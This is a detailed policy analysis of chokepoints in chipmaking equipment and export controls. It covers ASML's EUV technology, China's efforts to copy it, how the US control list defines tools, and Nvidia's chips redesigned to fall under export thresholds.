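Masks are the patterned plates that a scanner projects onto the wafer. The claim that Lasertec is the sole supplier comes from The Machine Behind AI, a self-published guide, and the figure for Tokyo Electron's coaters comes from Envalith's notes for investors.

A country's share of the world market can understate its control over a particular tool. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* puts the company's 2025 sales of EUV machines at €11.6 billion, or about $13 billion. Those sales, from only 48 machines, were a little under 10 per cent of the world market for chipmaking equipment. If ASML had sold nothing else, the Netherlands would have looked like a minor supplier even though it controlled the entire supply of EUV machines.

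Japan matters more than its market share suggests. Its 30 per cent share in 2015 looked like a distant second place, but a scanner is useless without a machine to coat wafers with resist and develop it afterwards, and Japan's Tokyo Electron makes nine in ten of those machines. By refusing to sell them, Japan could hold up a new fab almost as effectively as the Netherlands could by refusing to sell scanners.

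Near-monopolies also exist within types of tool that several companies make. Etching has three large suppliers, but each dominates some steps and sells nothing for others. According to Envalith, Tokyo Electron has the whole market for one kind of etching used in the newest transistor design. It had no sales for etching the deep vertical holes in flash memory, but Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Interview Report* describes a machine the company planned to introduce from 2026 to enter that market. These positions last because chipmakers choose one machine for a step and tune the rest of the process around it.

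Market shares also depend on how the market is defined, and companies define it to suit themselves. In 2022 Applied Materials announced that it had more than half the market for electron-beam inspection tools. Castellano (2026), in *Applied Materials Lost Share Across Key Semiconductor Equipment Markets in 2025*, objected that most inspection uses light and that KLA still dominated inspection as a whole. Both statements can be true, though Castellano sells market data and has an interest in such disputes.

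### Concentration and chokepoints

A market is concentrated when a few firms make most of the sales. Concentration does not by itself create a chokepoint, because the buyer may have a substitute or be able to do without the product. Writers on export controls often treat concentration as a chokepoint without noticing, partly because of the 47, 30 and 17 per cent figures.

Japan's Advantest and America's Teradyne have most of the market for chip testing equipment, so neither government could cut off a customer alone if the other country's firm made machines that would do the job. Similarly, the United States leads in etching equipment, but under an American ban a Chinese fab could still seek machines from Japan's Tokyo Electron for the steps they can handle.

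Ion implantation looks like a more promising target for US export controls because the two main suppliers are both American. But smaller Japanese firms also sell implanters, and their importance depends on whether they could expand production and whether their machines suit a given fab's process, neither of which can be determined from market share.

A chokepoint may also make up only a small share of equipment sales. Lasertec's inspection machines are a tiny part of world spending on chipmaking equipment, but makers of EUV masks need a way to find flaws, because any flaw in a mask appears on every chip printed with it.

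Even a complete monopoly is a chokepoint only for some products. ASML's monopoly on EUV made SMIC's 7-nanometre chips more expensive and scarcer, but did not stop production. It does not restrict 28-nanometre chips, which can be made without EUV.

Competition authorities partly determine how concentrated the industry becomes. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron abandoned a planned merger in 2015 after the US Department of Justice objected. Lam and KLA announced a merger that year and abandoned it in 2016. If both mergers had gone through, the five largest toolmakers would now be three. The first would also have combined a leading Japanese supplier with the largest American one, and governments would have had to decide which country's export controls applied to which products.

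### South Korea

South Korea is one of the largest chipmaking countries but a minor maker of chipmaking tools. Its fabs bought $25.8 billion of tools in 2025, 19 per cent of the world total, according to SEMI. Their share was also 19 per cent in 2015, when Korean toolmakers had under 3 per cent of sales.

South Korea has several toolmakers. SEMES, which belongs to Samsung, makes a range of machines, including ones for cleaning and coating. Wonik IPS and Jusung Engineering specialise in deposition, and PSK makes tools that strip off used resist. Hanmi Semiconductor sells the bonders that stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory. These bonders have given Hanmi a far stronger position than the others, because two Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory.

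Success in making chips does not bring success in making the machines for them. Samsung and SK Hynix built their fabs with American, Japanese and Dutch tools, and they had little reason to risk a production line on an untried local machine when they could buy a proven one. Korean toolmakers mostly developed as alternative suppliers to one or both of these customers. That probably limited their exports, since a chipmaker may hesitate to share its plans with a company owned by a competitor.

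Foreign firms also make tools in South Korea. In a 2022 study for CSET, Barbe and Hunt found that five of the ten largest toolmakers had production there: ASML, Lam, Tokyo Electron, Advantest and ASM International. Lam's site dates from 2019, and Korean officials seem to have helped bring it to the country. Lee Jae-myung, then a provincial governor and later South Korea's president, called "speeding up the localization of equipment and materials" one of the economy's biggest issues. Machines made in these plants still count as American, Japanese or Dutch when toolmakers are ranked by headquarters.

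South Korea matters more to export controls than its 3 per cent share suggests. Its firms could not replace an EUV scanner, but they sell deposition, cleaning and bonding tools, which a Chinese fab would look for elsewhere if the three main suppliers refused to sell.

### Headquarters, assembly and components

An ASML scanner is made in the Netherlands in the sense that the company has its head office there and assembles the machine there, but most of the machine's parts come from other countries. ASML relies on its 5,100 suppliers to manufacture most of its parts and modules.

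Germany is the clearest example of a country whose importance comes from components. Carl Zeiss SMT develops the projection optics for ASML's EUV scanners, and Trumpf, another German firm, makes the powerful lasers for the scanners' light sources. *The Machine Behind AI* describes both as sole suppliers. If so, Germany could stop the production of EUV machines, even though its share in Matheny's list is under 3 per cent. The share understates Germany's role because a ranking of toolmakers counts the whole price of a scanner under the Dutch firm that sells it.

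American parts are important to ASML as well. The International Trade Administration found that parts and accessories made up 82 per cent of American exports in this category to the Netherlands, compared with 22 per cent of those to the world. The figures are about ten years old, but ASML still has sites in a dozen American states, including California and Connecticut.

Governments can control chipmaking tools on several legal grounds. A country can require a licence for goods that leave its territory, so the place of assembly determines whose ordinary export controls apply. A government can also give orders to its own citizens and to companies based in its territory. A foreign machine that contains American technology can fall under the US Foreign Direct Product Rule.

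These differences would be academic if the toolmakers built everything at home. Barbe and Hunt found that all the leading ones had factories abroad. Applied Materials stated on its website that about half of its production took place in Singapore. Lam had built its largest plant in Malaysia. The study also used annual reports to measure how much of two American companies' manufacturing floor space lay overseas:

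| | 2005 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | 13% | 40% |
| KLA | 0% | 67% |

Lam did not publish the same data. Floor space is a crude measure, since a hall for routine assembly can take up more room than one for the most valuable work. Trade statistics suggest a slower change. According to Barbe and Hunt, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands still produced most of the world's tool exports in 2020, with the United States and Japan exporting about the same amount. Exports from Singapore and similar places had grown, but since the middle of the decade they had grown only as fast as the world total. Export data also leave out machines sold to fabs in the country that made them, so they understate production in the United States and Japan.

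The companies said they moved production to be near their Asian customers, partly because the machines are bulky and expensive to ship. They also said they had acquired some plants by buying foreign firms, and KLA's founder said the company chose Israel for its skilled people over places with better tax incentives. None cited export controls as a reason. These explanations are self-serving, as Barbe and Hunt point out, but most of the plants predate the disputes with China. Dutch toolmakers had moved very little production, according to reviewers of the study who knew the industry.

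Export controls could still give American firms a reason to move more production abroad. The three largest had told investors that they could supply blacklisted Chinese chipmakers from their overseas factories if necessary. An ordinary American licence requirement would often not prevent that. The Foreign Direct Product Rule can, but Barbe and Hunt warned that using it would encourage companies to stop using American technology in their products over the long run. Barbe and Hunt's figures end before the October 2022 controls, so they cannot show whether that has happened.

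### Singapore, Malaysia and the word "democratic"

Matheny and Flynn's point that the supplier countries are democracies holds for headquarters, leaving aside the small Chinese share. It is harder to make for the factories. Barbe and Hunt noted which host countries belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement and which of the others coordinated with it. These were the ones outside it:

| Host country | Firms with plants there | Coordinated closely with Wassenaar in 2022? |
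|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Applied Materials, KLA, ASM International | Yes |
| Taiwan | ASML, Lam, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Israel | Applied Materials, KLA | Yes |
| Malaysia | Lam, Advantest | No |
| Thailand | Hitachi High-Tech | No |
| China | ASML, KLA, Hitachi High-Tech | No |

The last row shows that three of the ten largest toolmakers had some production in China, which fits poorly with the idea that democracies have a monopoly on these tools. The table does not show what they made there, and there is no reason to think it included their most advanced machines.

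Democracy is also a poor predictor of which countries cooperate on export controls. Singapore, which the same party has governed since 1959, coordinated its controls closely, while Malaysia, where voters voted out the government in 2018, did not. Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and its membership makes new controls slow and sometimes impossible to agree on. Taiwan, a democracy, is not a member.

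The word has a purpose in the original argument, because elected governments with a free press may be more likely to refuse to supply chips for repression. But whether a government will forbid its own companies to sell a machine depends on the country's alliances, its view of China and how much money it stands to lose. The Dutch government, for example, objected to the MATCH Act even though it is as democratic as any other.

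A country that hosts a foreign company's plant does not fully control it. Lam's factory in Malaysia depends on the company's designs and engineers, so the Malaysian government could not simply take over the business and sell to China. It could, however, decline to help enforce the controls, for instance by not checking where a shipment goes. The United States can control exports of those machines because Lam is an American company and its products contain American technology, and this control depends little on whether Malaysia holds elections.

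## Why the most advanced tools are hard to copy

A government can withhold a machine only until the buyer can build one. Matheny and Flynn believed that China would need a very long time to build the most advanced tools, and most of their other premises matter little if they were wrong. EUV lithography is the best evidence for their view, since only one company has ever sold a working scanner. Plasma etchers are evidence against it, because in 2015 the US government found that China was already making a type of etcher that American firms could not sell there without a licence.

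### How an EUV scanner works

According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, neither lamps nor lasers can produce EUV light directly, so the company needed a new kind of light source and chose to make the light from tin. TRUMPF's *Next year there'll be smartphones with EUV chips* describes how the machine drops 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a vacuum chamber, where a carbon dioxide laser hits each one. The laser turns the tin into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. The plasma reaches around 200,000°C and gives off a burst of EUV light.

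The tin beads travel at about 300 kilometres an hour, according to *Inside ASML*, a guide by manishklach on a personal website. They are 1.7 millimetres apart, so the laser has 20 millionths of a second for each. It has to hit every bead twice, first to prepare the tin and then to turn it into plasma. The tin also spatters, so hydrogen flows through the chamber to keep particles off the laser optics. ASML considered other light sources but expected this one to need less downtime and to scale to higher power.

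Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and be focused with mirrors instead of lenses. Ordinary mirrors absorb it too, so an EUV mirror has dozens of alternating layers, normally of molybdenum and silicon. Each boundary between layers reflects a little light, and these reflections reinforce one another if each pair of layers is just under 7 nanometres thick, about half the wavelength.

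Even these mirrors reflect only about 70 per cent of the light. Manishklach counts 11 of them between the source and the wafer:

share of light that arrives = 0.70^11 = 2 per cent

If a rival's mirrors each reflected 65 per cent of the light, only 0.9 per cent would reach the wafer, and each exposure would take more than twice as long. A small shortfall in one part of the machine can therefore make it uneconomic.

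The mirrors absorb the lost light as heat, which slightly distorts them. According to Silicon Canals, the machine continuously measures and corrects itself as temperatures and movements change. Traces of oil or water vapour in the vacuum also break down under EUV light and foul the mirrors. TNO, a Dutch research institute that worked on the early machines, recalls in *A partnership built on the dream of EUV success* (2023) that nobody had previously done such precise work in a vacuum that stayed ultra-clean.

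A moving stage carries the wafer through this vacuum. ASML states that the stage positions the wafer to within a quarter of a nanometre, roughly the width of an atom, and checks and adjusts the position 20,000 times a second. The robot that loads the wafer keeps its surface temperature uniform to within two thousandths of a degree. Silicon expands when it warms, and a rise of two thousandths of a degree makes a 300-millimetre wafer about 1.6 nanometres wider. ASML's total allowance for overlay, the misalignment between layers of a chip, was 2.4 nanometres at the 5-nanometre node.

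### How ASML developed it

Soviet scientists did the underlying research on multilayer mirrors in the 1970s. *Making EUV*, a company history (Hofman, 2022), credits Hiroo Kinoshita with projecting the first EUV images in Japan in the mid-1980s. Laboratories in the United States and the Netherlands then took up the idea.

Much of the early engineering took place at American national laboratories, including Sandia. A consortium of chipmakers paid for it, and ASML joined the programme in 1999. When the consortium finished its prototype in 2001, its backers were Intel, Motorola, AMD, Micron, Infineon and IBM. According to *The Fab visualizations*, most of the engineers present believed that a production machine was less than five years away, but it took eighteen years.

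ASML built its early EUV machines, the Alpha Demo Tools, with Philips, Zeiss and TNO. In 2010 it shipped a prototype to the research site of an Asian chipmaker. According to the encyclopedia article *ASML Holding*, Intel agreed in 2012 to invest $4.1 billion in the company for a 15 per cent stake, partly to speed up EUV and partly for a move to larger wafers. The light source was delaying the project, so in 2013 ASML bought the company that made it, Cymer of San Diego. The first commercial chips made with EUV appeared in 2019.

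*EUV lithography systems* puts ASML's own spending on EUV research at more than €6 billion over 17 years. China seems unlikely to have to match both figures, although IAPS argues that it will. The full cost was higher, because the €6 billion leaves out the national laboratories, the purchase of Cymer and much of what suppliers and customers spent. But ASML's spending comes to only about €350 million a year, and Khan's 2021 paper put China's subsidies to its chip industry at about $15 billion a year, so Beijing can afford an EUV programme. It also knows that the method works and which light source to choose, which the engineers of the 1990s did not.

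### What keeps competitors out

Much of what ASML has is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down. Such knowledge is harder to buy than ASML's other assets. ASML had more than 13,700 patents by 2019, which patent offices publish for any competitor to read, but nobody has built a commercial scanner from them.

But engineers can take their skill to a new employer. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) found that a Chinese EUV project had hired former ASML staff, some of whom worked under false names. China's wider recruitment drive offered chip experts signing bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000. People familiar with the project told Reuters that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without these recruits. ASML lets only selected employees see EUV information and has them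 sign secrecy agreements, but these are hard to enforce abroad. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. The engineer filed for bankruptcy and still does business in Beijing.

ASML's suppliers are hard to poach. Winston, a writer on the chip industry, notes that the hardest parts of an EUV scanner each have exactly one qualified supplier. A rival would have to reproduce Zeiss's optics, Trumpf's laser and Cymer's tin source, each of which took a specialised company years to develop. Zeiss needs months to make a mirror. It develops the optics, mountings and measuring systems jointly with ASML, which owns 24.9 per cent of Zeiss's chip business, according to the Korean news report *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과"* (권, 2026). Even ASML is limited by the supply of optics during the current boom in AI chips, according to *Zeiss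 races to break ASML's EUV optics bottleneck* (Li, 2026).

Toolmakers also need customers who will work with an unfinished machine. Some faults appear only after a machine has processed thousands of wafers, and a chipmaker has to develop its photoresist, masks and inspection methods while the scanner is still changing. ASML did this work with the world's leading chipmakers, whereas a Chinese toolmaker has Huawei and SMIC, neither of which has run an EUV production line.

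Before Huawei got involved, nobody had both the money and the influence to make a fab commit to an unproven Chinese scanner. This obstacle may be shrinking. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Financial Times investigation which found that Huawei was funding lithography suppliers and helping them place their machines in Chinese fabs. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, called this "a project management role".

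Reliability takes time to achieve, however much a company spends. At 50,000 beads a second, the light source has to hit more than four billion beads on every full day of production. TRUMPF said the source's uptime rose gradually to 90 per cent, which still leaves a machine out of action for more than a month each year. A laboratory machine is a success if it prints one good wafer, but a fab has to print thousands a week with consistent results from month to month.

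The last obstacle is that a competitor would have few sales over which to spread its research costs. *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that ASML has documented 314 EUV scanners in operation worldwide and 26 retired, none of them in mainland China. If those 340 are all it has sold, the €6 billion of research comes to about €18 million a machine, a small part of the price. A competitor that spent the same amount and sold 40 machines would have to recover €150 million on each. It would also have to keep up with ASML's ongoing research, which cost €2 billion in 2019 alone.

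High costs and low expected returns discourage private companies from copying these tools. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* argues that, for other tools, Dutch and Japanese firms would have had to spend billions of dollars to compete with American firms for a small and unprofitable share of the market. Such costs are much less likely to deter a government that wants the machine for strategic reasons and can write them off.

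### The etchers that China could make

A plasma etcher turns a gas into plasma and pulls charged particles straight down onto the wafer, so they cut downwards much faster than sideways. The legal name for this directional cutting is "anisotropic plasma dry etching".

In 2014 American firms needed a licence to sell China chip-etching machines designed for features of 65 nanometres or less, if their results varied by no more than 10 per cent across the wafer. American law let the Commerce Department reconsider a control when the target country could get comparable goods elsewhere. That July the trade association SEMI petitioned the department for a review, arguing that Chinese companies were making these machines themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014) opened the review in September. It was the first of its kind in more than 20 years,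 according to Electronic Design's *SEMI wins semiconductor etch equipment export control ruling*.

Officials travelled to China and visited a company that made the etchers and a chipmaker that used one. The notice in the Federal Register (2015) records their conclusion: China had etchers of comparable quality, in sufficient quantity, and the American control was therefore ineffective. The decontrol then took a year and a half:

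- **February 2015:** BIS announced the finding and proposed that the Wassenaar Arrangement drop the control.
- **May 2015:** BIS made the etchers eligible for a licence exception for civilian buyers, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015).
- **December 2015:** The Wassenaar members agreed to remove the control.
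- **September 2016:** BIS deleted it from the American list, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016).

American exports of chipmaking tools to China more than doubled between 2014 and 2019, and Khan attributes this especially to controls covering fewer tools. BIS did not name the Chinese manufacturer, but it was most likely AMEC, whose founder, Gerald Yin, had worked for Lam Research and Applied Materials in California.

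The decision is weaker evidence than it seems. SEMI's members stood to gain sales from it, although officials checked the claim themselves. More importantly, the officials measured Chinese etchers against a 65-nanometre threshold when Intel was already selling 14-nanometre chips. They found that China could make an etcher advanced enough to fall under the control, which is much easier than matching Lam's best. Washington later reversed course. The Federal Register's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added more types of tool to the control list, and IAPS includes advanced etchers among the machines that now need a licence.

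No Chinese firm had a comparable lithography machine in 2015, or for years afterwards. Much of the difference between etchers and lithography machines comes from what they do. An etcher treats the whole wafer at once and follows a stencil already on it. It has to cut evenly, but it does not form an image or line one layer up with another, so it needs no projection optics and no stage accurate to the width of an atom. Its main parts are vacuum pumps, gas controls and electrical power supplies, which several companies make and other industries also use.

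Etchers are also easier for a new company to sell than scanners. A fab uses many etchers, for steps that range from easy to extremely difficult. A new company can start with an easy step, let a customer try one machine beside the ones it already uses, and use the income and experience to attempt something harder. A new scanner maker has no comparable easy start in an advanced fab, because a scanner costs far more, every critical layer depends on it, and its patterns have to line up with layers that other machines printed.

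### China's EUV prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed an EUV prototype early that year. Its main sources were two unnamed people with knowledge of the project. The machine filled almost an entire factory floor, whereas ASML's largest is about the size of a school bus. The team had tried and failed to build one that size, and made theirs much bigger to get more power.

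By this account, the prototype generates EUV light. One source said a state optics institute in Changchun had made the machine operational by feeding the light into its optical system. The prototype had not produced a working chip. The optics were its main weakness because the team could not obtain mirrors comparable to Zeiss's. The team had taken parts from older ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer's identity. It was also using restricted components from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates were disassembling and reassembling lithography parts.

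The prototype is a real achievement, and it came sooner than most outsiders expected. In April 2025, when it was probably already running, judging by Reuters' dates, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

But a machine that depends on salvaged parts is hard to reproduce. China could run out of old ASML components long before it had equipped a fab, so it would have to learn to make the parts as well as assemble them. ASML's own history also suggests that the stages after a prototype are slow:

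| Stage | ASML | China |
|---|---|---|
| First working prototype | 2001 | Early 2025 |
| Prototype at a chipmaker's research site | 2010 | None reported |
| Working chips from the prototype | Before 2019 | Official goal 2028; project insiders expect 2030 |
| Commercial chips | 2019 | None reported |

ASML gave Reuters 2001 as the date of its first prototype. TNO, however, counts the Alpha Demo Tools as the first prototypes, and manishklach dates the first full demonstration to 2006. Counting from 2006 would cut ASML's time from prototype to commercial chips from 18 years to 13.

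Little has emerged about the Shenzhen machine since. In September, Köhler (2026) wrote in *Ist die Stellung von Zeiss auf dem Weltmarkt durch China gefährdet?* that it had still made no working chip, but relied on the Reuters report for this. The team might well have kept quiet if it had succeeded in the meantime.

More is known about a separate Chinese light source, a prototype exhibited in October 2026 by Langdao Silex, a Shanghai company that started in 2024. A claimed 90 per cent of its parts were made in China. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) reports an output of just over 15 watts from a 1,000-watt laser and a continuous running time of 100 hours. ASML was using 250-watt sources in 2018. With 15 watts and the same optics, an exposure that took 15 seconds on ASML's 2018 machine would take more than four minutes. To reach 250 watts at the same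 efficiency, Langdao would need a laser of about 17,000 watts, and efficiency may not hold at that power.

These specifications come from the company, and EconoTimes could not confirm in *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) that they describe the model on display. The comparison with ASML is somewhat unfair, because Langdao sells this model as a low-power source and is developing a more powerful one. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names power and long-term stability as the remaining engineering problems. Tom's Hardware, in *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, judged the product to be years from viability.

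Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that the South Korean firm Esol could also truthfully claim to have built an EUV source and printed a pattern with it, but that this would mean little for commercial production. He suspected that China publicised such prototypes partly to persuade the United States that its restrictions were pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University added that state-funded projects have to show results to keep their funding.

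China's progress with immersion DUV may be a better guide, because that technology is about 20 years old and Chinese firms have got further with it. At the start of 2023, CSIS judged China's leading lithography firm, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, to be more than 15 years behind. The firm's most advanced machine was a prototype "dry" scanner, which is less advanced than an immersion scanner. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China had begun limited production of immersion scanners by July 2026. A country that is 15 years behind can evidently reach the same point in much less than 15 years.

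But the Financial Times investigation found that the most advanced Chinese scanner, which SMIC and Huawei are testing, uses projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so it is unclear how the lenses got there. If Chinese firms still need German lenses for immersion DUV, they will probably continue to have difficulty with EUV mirrors.

### When China might have a production machine

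Frank Rohmund, who heads Zeiss's chip business, called 15 years a "reasonable" estimate for China to develop its own EUV scanner, though he said its progress was hard to measure. Fouquet gave a similar figure in a November 2026 interview, summarized in 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026), but he was describing how far Chinese chipmaking lags without EUV. The headline presented it as the time China needs to catch up.

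| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Event | Expected | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Chinese government | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 | Reuters |
| December 2025 | People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 | Reuters |
| September 2026 | Frank Rohmund, Zeiss | China's own EUV scanner | About 2041 | 권 |
| October 2026 | Langdao's exhibition staff | Mass production of its light source | 2029–2031 | EconoTimes |
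| October 2026 | Experts interviewed in South Korea | A viable EUV scanner | After 2036 | Jo |
| November 2026 | Christophe Fouquet, ASML | None; estimate of the present gap | 10–15 years behind | 凤凰网 |

Most of these forecasts are compatible because they describe different events. The Shenzhen team could make a working chip in 2030, and China could still lack a competitive scanner in 2040.

None of the forecasters is fully reliable. Rohmund and Fouquet know the machine best, but they have to reassure investors, and both argue against tighter controls on DUV sales. The people in Shenzhen know their own prototype but may underestimate the work that follows, as the American consortium did in 2001. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that there was "no doubt" a Chinese light source was technically feasible and that the only question was when. Koch thought China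 would make meaningful progress once its source was powerful, reliable and clean enough. Judging by Langdao's figures, at least one Chinese company's source appears to be far less powerful than needed.

A Chinese EUV scanner would be useful even if it were worse than ASML's, as long as it improved on SMIC's current method of printing each difficult layer several times with immersion DUV. EUV cuts the number of exposures for a 7-nanometre chip by more than two-thirds, so a Chinese EUV scanner that printed accurately could run at a third of the speed of an immersion scanner and still process as many chips, with fewer etching steps and fewer chances of misalignment. No private chipmaker with access to ASML's machines would buy such a scanner, but SMIC might, especially if the state paid for it. China could have one well before Rohmund's 2041, though probably some years after the first working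 chip.

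## Whether the law can say exactly which tools are controlled

Matheny and Flynn's third premise was that tools are easy to define. A good definition lets a seller and a customs officer agree on whether a machine needs a licence. It also covers the machines that worry the government and leaves out the rest. EUV scanners are easy to define by both standards, because no other scanner on the market uses light with a wavelength below 193 nanometres, and fabs buy them only for advanced chips. Lawyers can also describe most other tools exactly, but those descriptions only roughly separate tools for advanced chipmaking from tools for ordinary chipmaking.

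### How the American list describes a tool

The American definitions are in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. Every item on the list has a classification number. In 3B001, the 3 stands for electronics and the B for production and testing equipment. As of August 2026, these were the main numbers for chipmaking tools:

| Number | Main contents | When a sale to China needs a licence |
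|---|---|---|
| 3B001 | EUV scanners, the best immersion scanners, advanced etching and deposition tools | For the advanced tools, always |
| 3B002 | Inspection tools for EUV masks, some testers | For the EUV inspection tools, always |
| 3B993 | Slightly less advanced scanners, etching, deposition and inspection tools | Mainly when the buyer is on the Entity List, makes advanced chips or makes tools |
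| 3B991 | Ordinary tools | Only under an end-user or end-use rule |

Some entries define a tool by its performance. For example, an inspection tool for 300-millimetre wafers can fall under 3B993 if it detects defects of 21 nanometres or less.

Other entries describe how a machine is built. One kind of etcher falls under 3B001 if it has a pulsed radio-frequency power source, a gas valve that switches in under 300 milliseconds, and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately controlled temperature elements. A similar etcher with a 400-millisecond valve and 12 elements falls under 3B993.

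A third way to define controlled tools is by the materials they deposit or remove. Advanced chips have such narrow wiring that chipmakers replace some of the usual metals with cobalt, ruthenium or molybdenum, so the list covers many machines that deposit those three metals. It also covers etchers that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon. Chipmakers need this difference in speed to make the newest transistors, because they stack layers of both materials and then etch away the silicon-germanium.

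An export rule can identify advanced tools by the materials they use only if ordinary fabs don't use those materials. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted a class of machines that fill holes with "cobalt or tungsten". A company replied that fabs had used such machines with tungsten for more than two decades, on chips of 90 nanometres and above. Another entry, on thin cobalt layers, covered machines widely used at 65 nanometres. In the October 2023 revision, BIS (2023) rewrote the first entry and dropped the second, agreeing that it was poorly targeted. It also replaced "capable of" with "designed for" in places, because many old machines can do things they weren't bought to do.

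The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) corrected these drafting mistakes about a year later. It maintained that the tools it added in 2023 were, with limited exceptions, used only for logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with the transistor designs introduced at about that node. If so, technical definitions can pick out advanced tools fairly well, but regulators have to keep revising them. The drawback is that calibrated controls, as BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) puts it, "tend to be more complex than broader controls".

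### Working out whether a scanner is covered

For scanners that use light of 193 nanometres or longer, the list combines resolution with overlay. The seller works out the resolution with the Rayleigh formula, but uses a fixed number, the K factor, in place of the k1 that a fab achieves in practice. The current K factor is 0.25. For an immersion scanner with a numerical aperture of 1.35:

legal resolution = 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 = 35.7 nanometres

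The threshold is 45 nanometres or less, so the scanner meets the first condition. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools* gives a resolution of 38 nanometres for two such machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The difference has no legal effect because the law uses the formula.

The K factor has changed. Until October 2023 the American list used 0.35:

old legal resolution = 0.35 × 193 / 1.35 = 50.0 nanometres

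That calculation put the same scanner outside the control. Under the old formula, a scanner would have needed an aperture of 1.50 to reach 45 nanometres, but water limits the aperture to about 1.44, so no scanner that used water could have qualified. This fits Khan's finding that in 2020 the only scanners on the list for China were EUV machines. With K at 0.25, the required aperture is 1.07, just above the limit of 1 for a lens in air. BIS could therefore bring immersion scanners within the resolution test, and leave out the older dry ones, by changing one constant.

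Which entry a scanner falls under then depends on its "dedicated chuck overlay", the law's term for how accurately a scanner lines up a new pattern with one that the same machine printed earlier. In ASML's test, as Raaijmakers describes it, the scanner prints 49 marks in one exposure field, prints them again in the next layer, and measures how far apart the two sets are. A value of 1.50 nanometres or less puts the scanner in 3B001, and a value above 1.50 and up to 2.40 puts it in 3B993.

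| ASML scanner | Overlay on one machine (nm) | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| NXT:2100i | 0.9 | 3B001 |
| NXT:2050i | 0.7–0.8 on its best wafers | 3B001 |
| NXT:1980i | Disputed; regulators treat it as above 1.50 | 3B993 |
| XT:1900i (2007) | 4.6 | 3B991 |

All four have the same legal resolution. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government bans even simpler chipmaking tools from export to China* gives the figure for the NXT:2100i.

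The NXT:1980i is hard to classify. A trade notice from its launch, *EUV Lithography System* (2015), gives the NXT:1980Di version an overlay of 1.2 nanometres, which would put it in 3B001, but regulators have treated the model as less precise than 1.5 nanometres. ASML (2024) announced that the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i would now need Dutch licences, as the NXT:2000i and later models already did.

The two numbers most likely differ because they measure different things. A manufacturer can quote the overlay of a typical wafer, the overlay of its best wafers, or the worst overlay it guarantees to a customer. The American rule uses the "maximum" value but does not specify how many wafers to test or what statistic to use. The same list is more specific about machines that write masks, for which it requires the mean plus three standard deviations. The omission is surprising because a difference of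 a few tenths of a nanometre determines whether every Chinese buyer of a scanner needs a licence or only some do.

The thresholds are also a matter of policy. Van Gerven (2023) reported in *New US export restrictions sideline Dutch government* that in late 2023 the Dutch government set its overlay threshold at 1.5 nanometres and Washington set one at 2.4. ASML sold the machines in between, and its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) described the American restriction on them as applying to a limited number of advanced fabs. Nothing changes physically at either number. A scanner with an overlay of 2.5 nanometres can still make advanced chips, though it will probably spoil more of them.

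### Nvidia's redesigned chips

Chips have measurable properties too, and they show what a manufacturer can do with a published threshold. The October 2022 rule covered a chip if it met two conditions. The first was a performance score of at least 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The second was a data link to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, had one called the A100 that only just qualified:

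performance score = 312 × 16 = 4,992

Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800. It did calculations as fast as the A100, but its link ran at 400 gigabytes a second, so it needed no licence. Nvidia later did the same with its next chip, the H100, and called the result the H800.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link speed from the test. It kept the score threshold of 4,800 and added lower thresholds that also depended on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored just below the lower threshold of 2,400.

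| Chip | Performance score | Link (GB/s) | Covered by the 2022 rule? | Covered by the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

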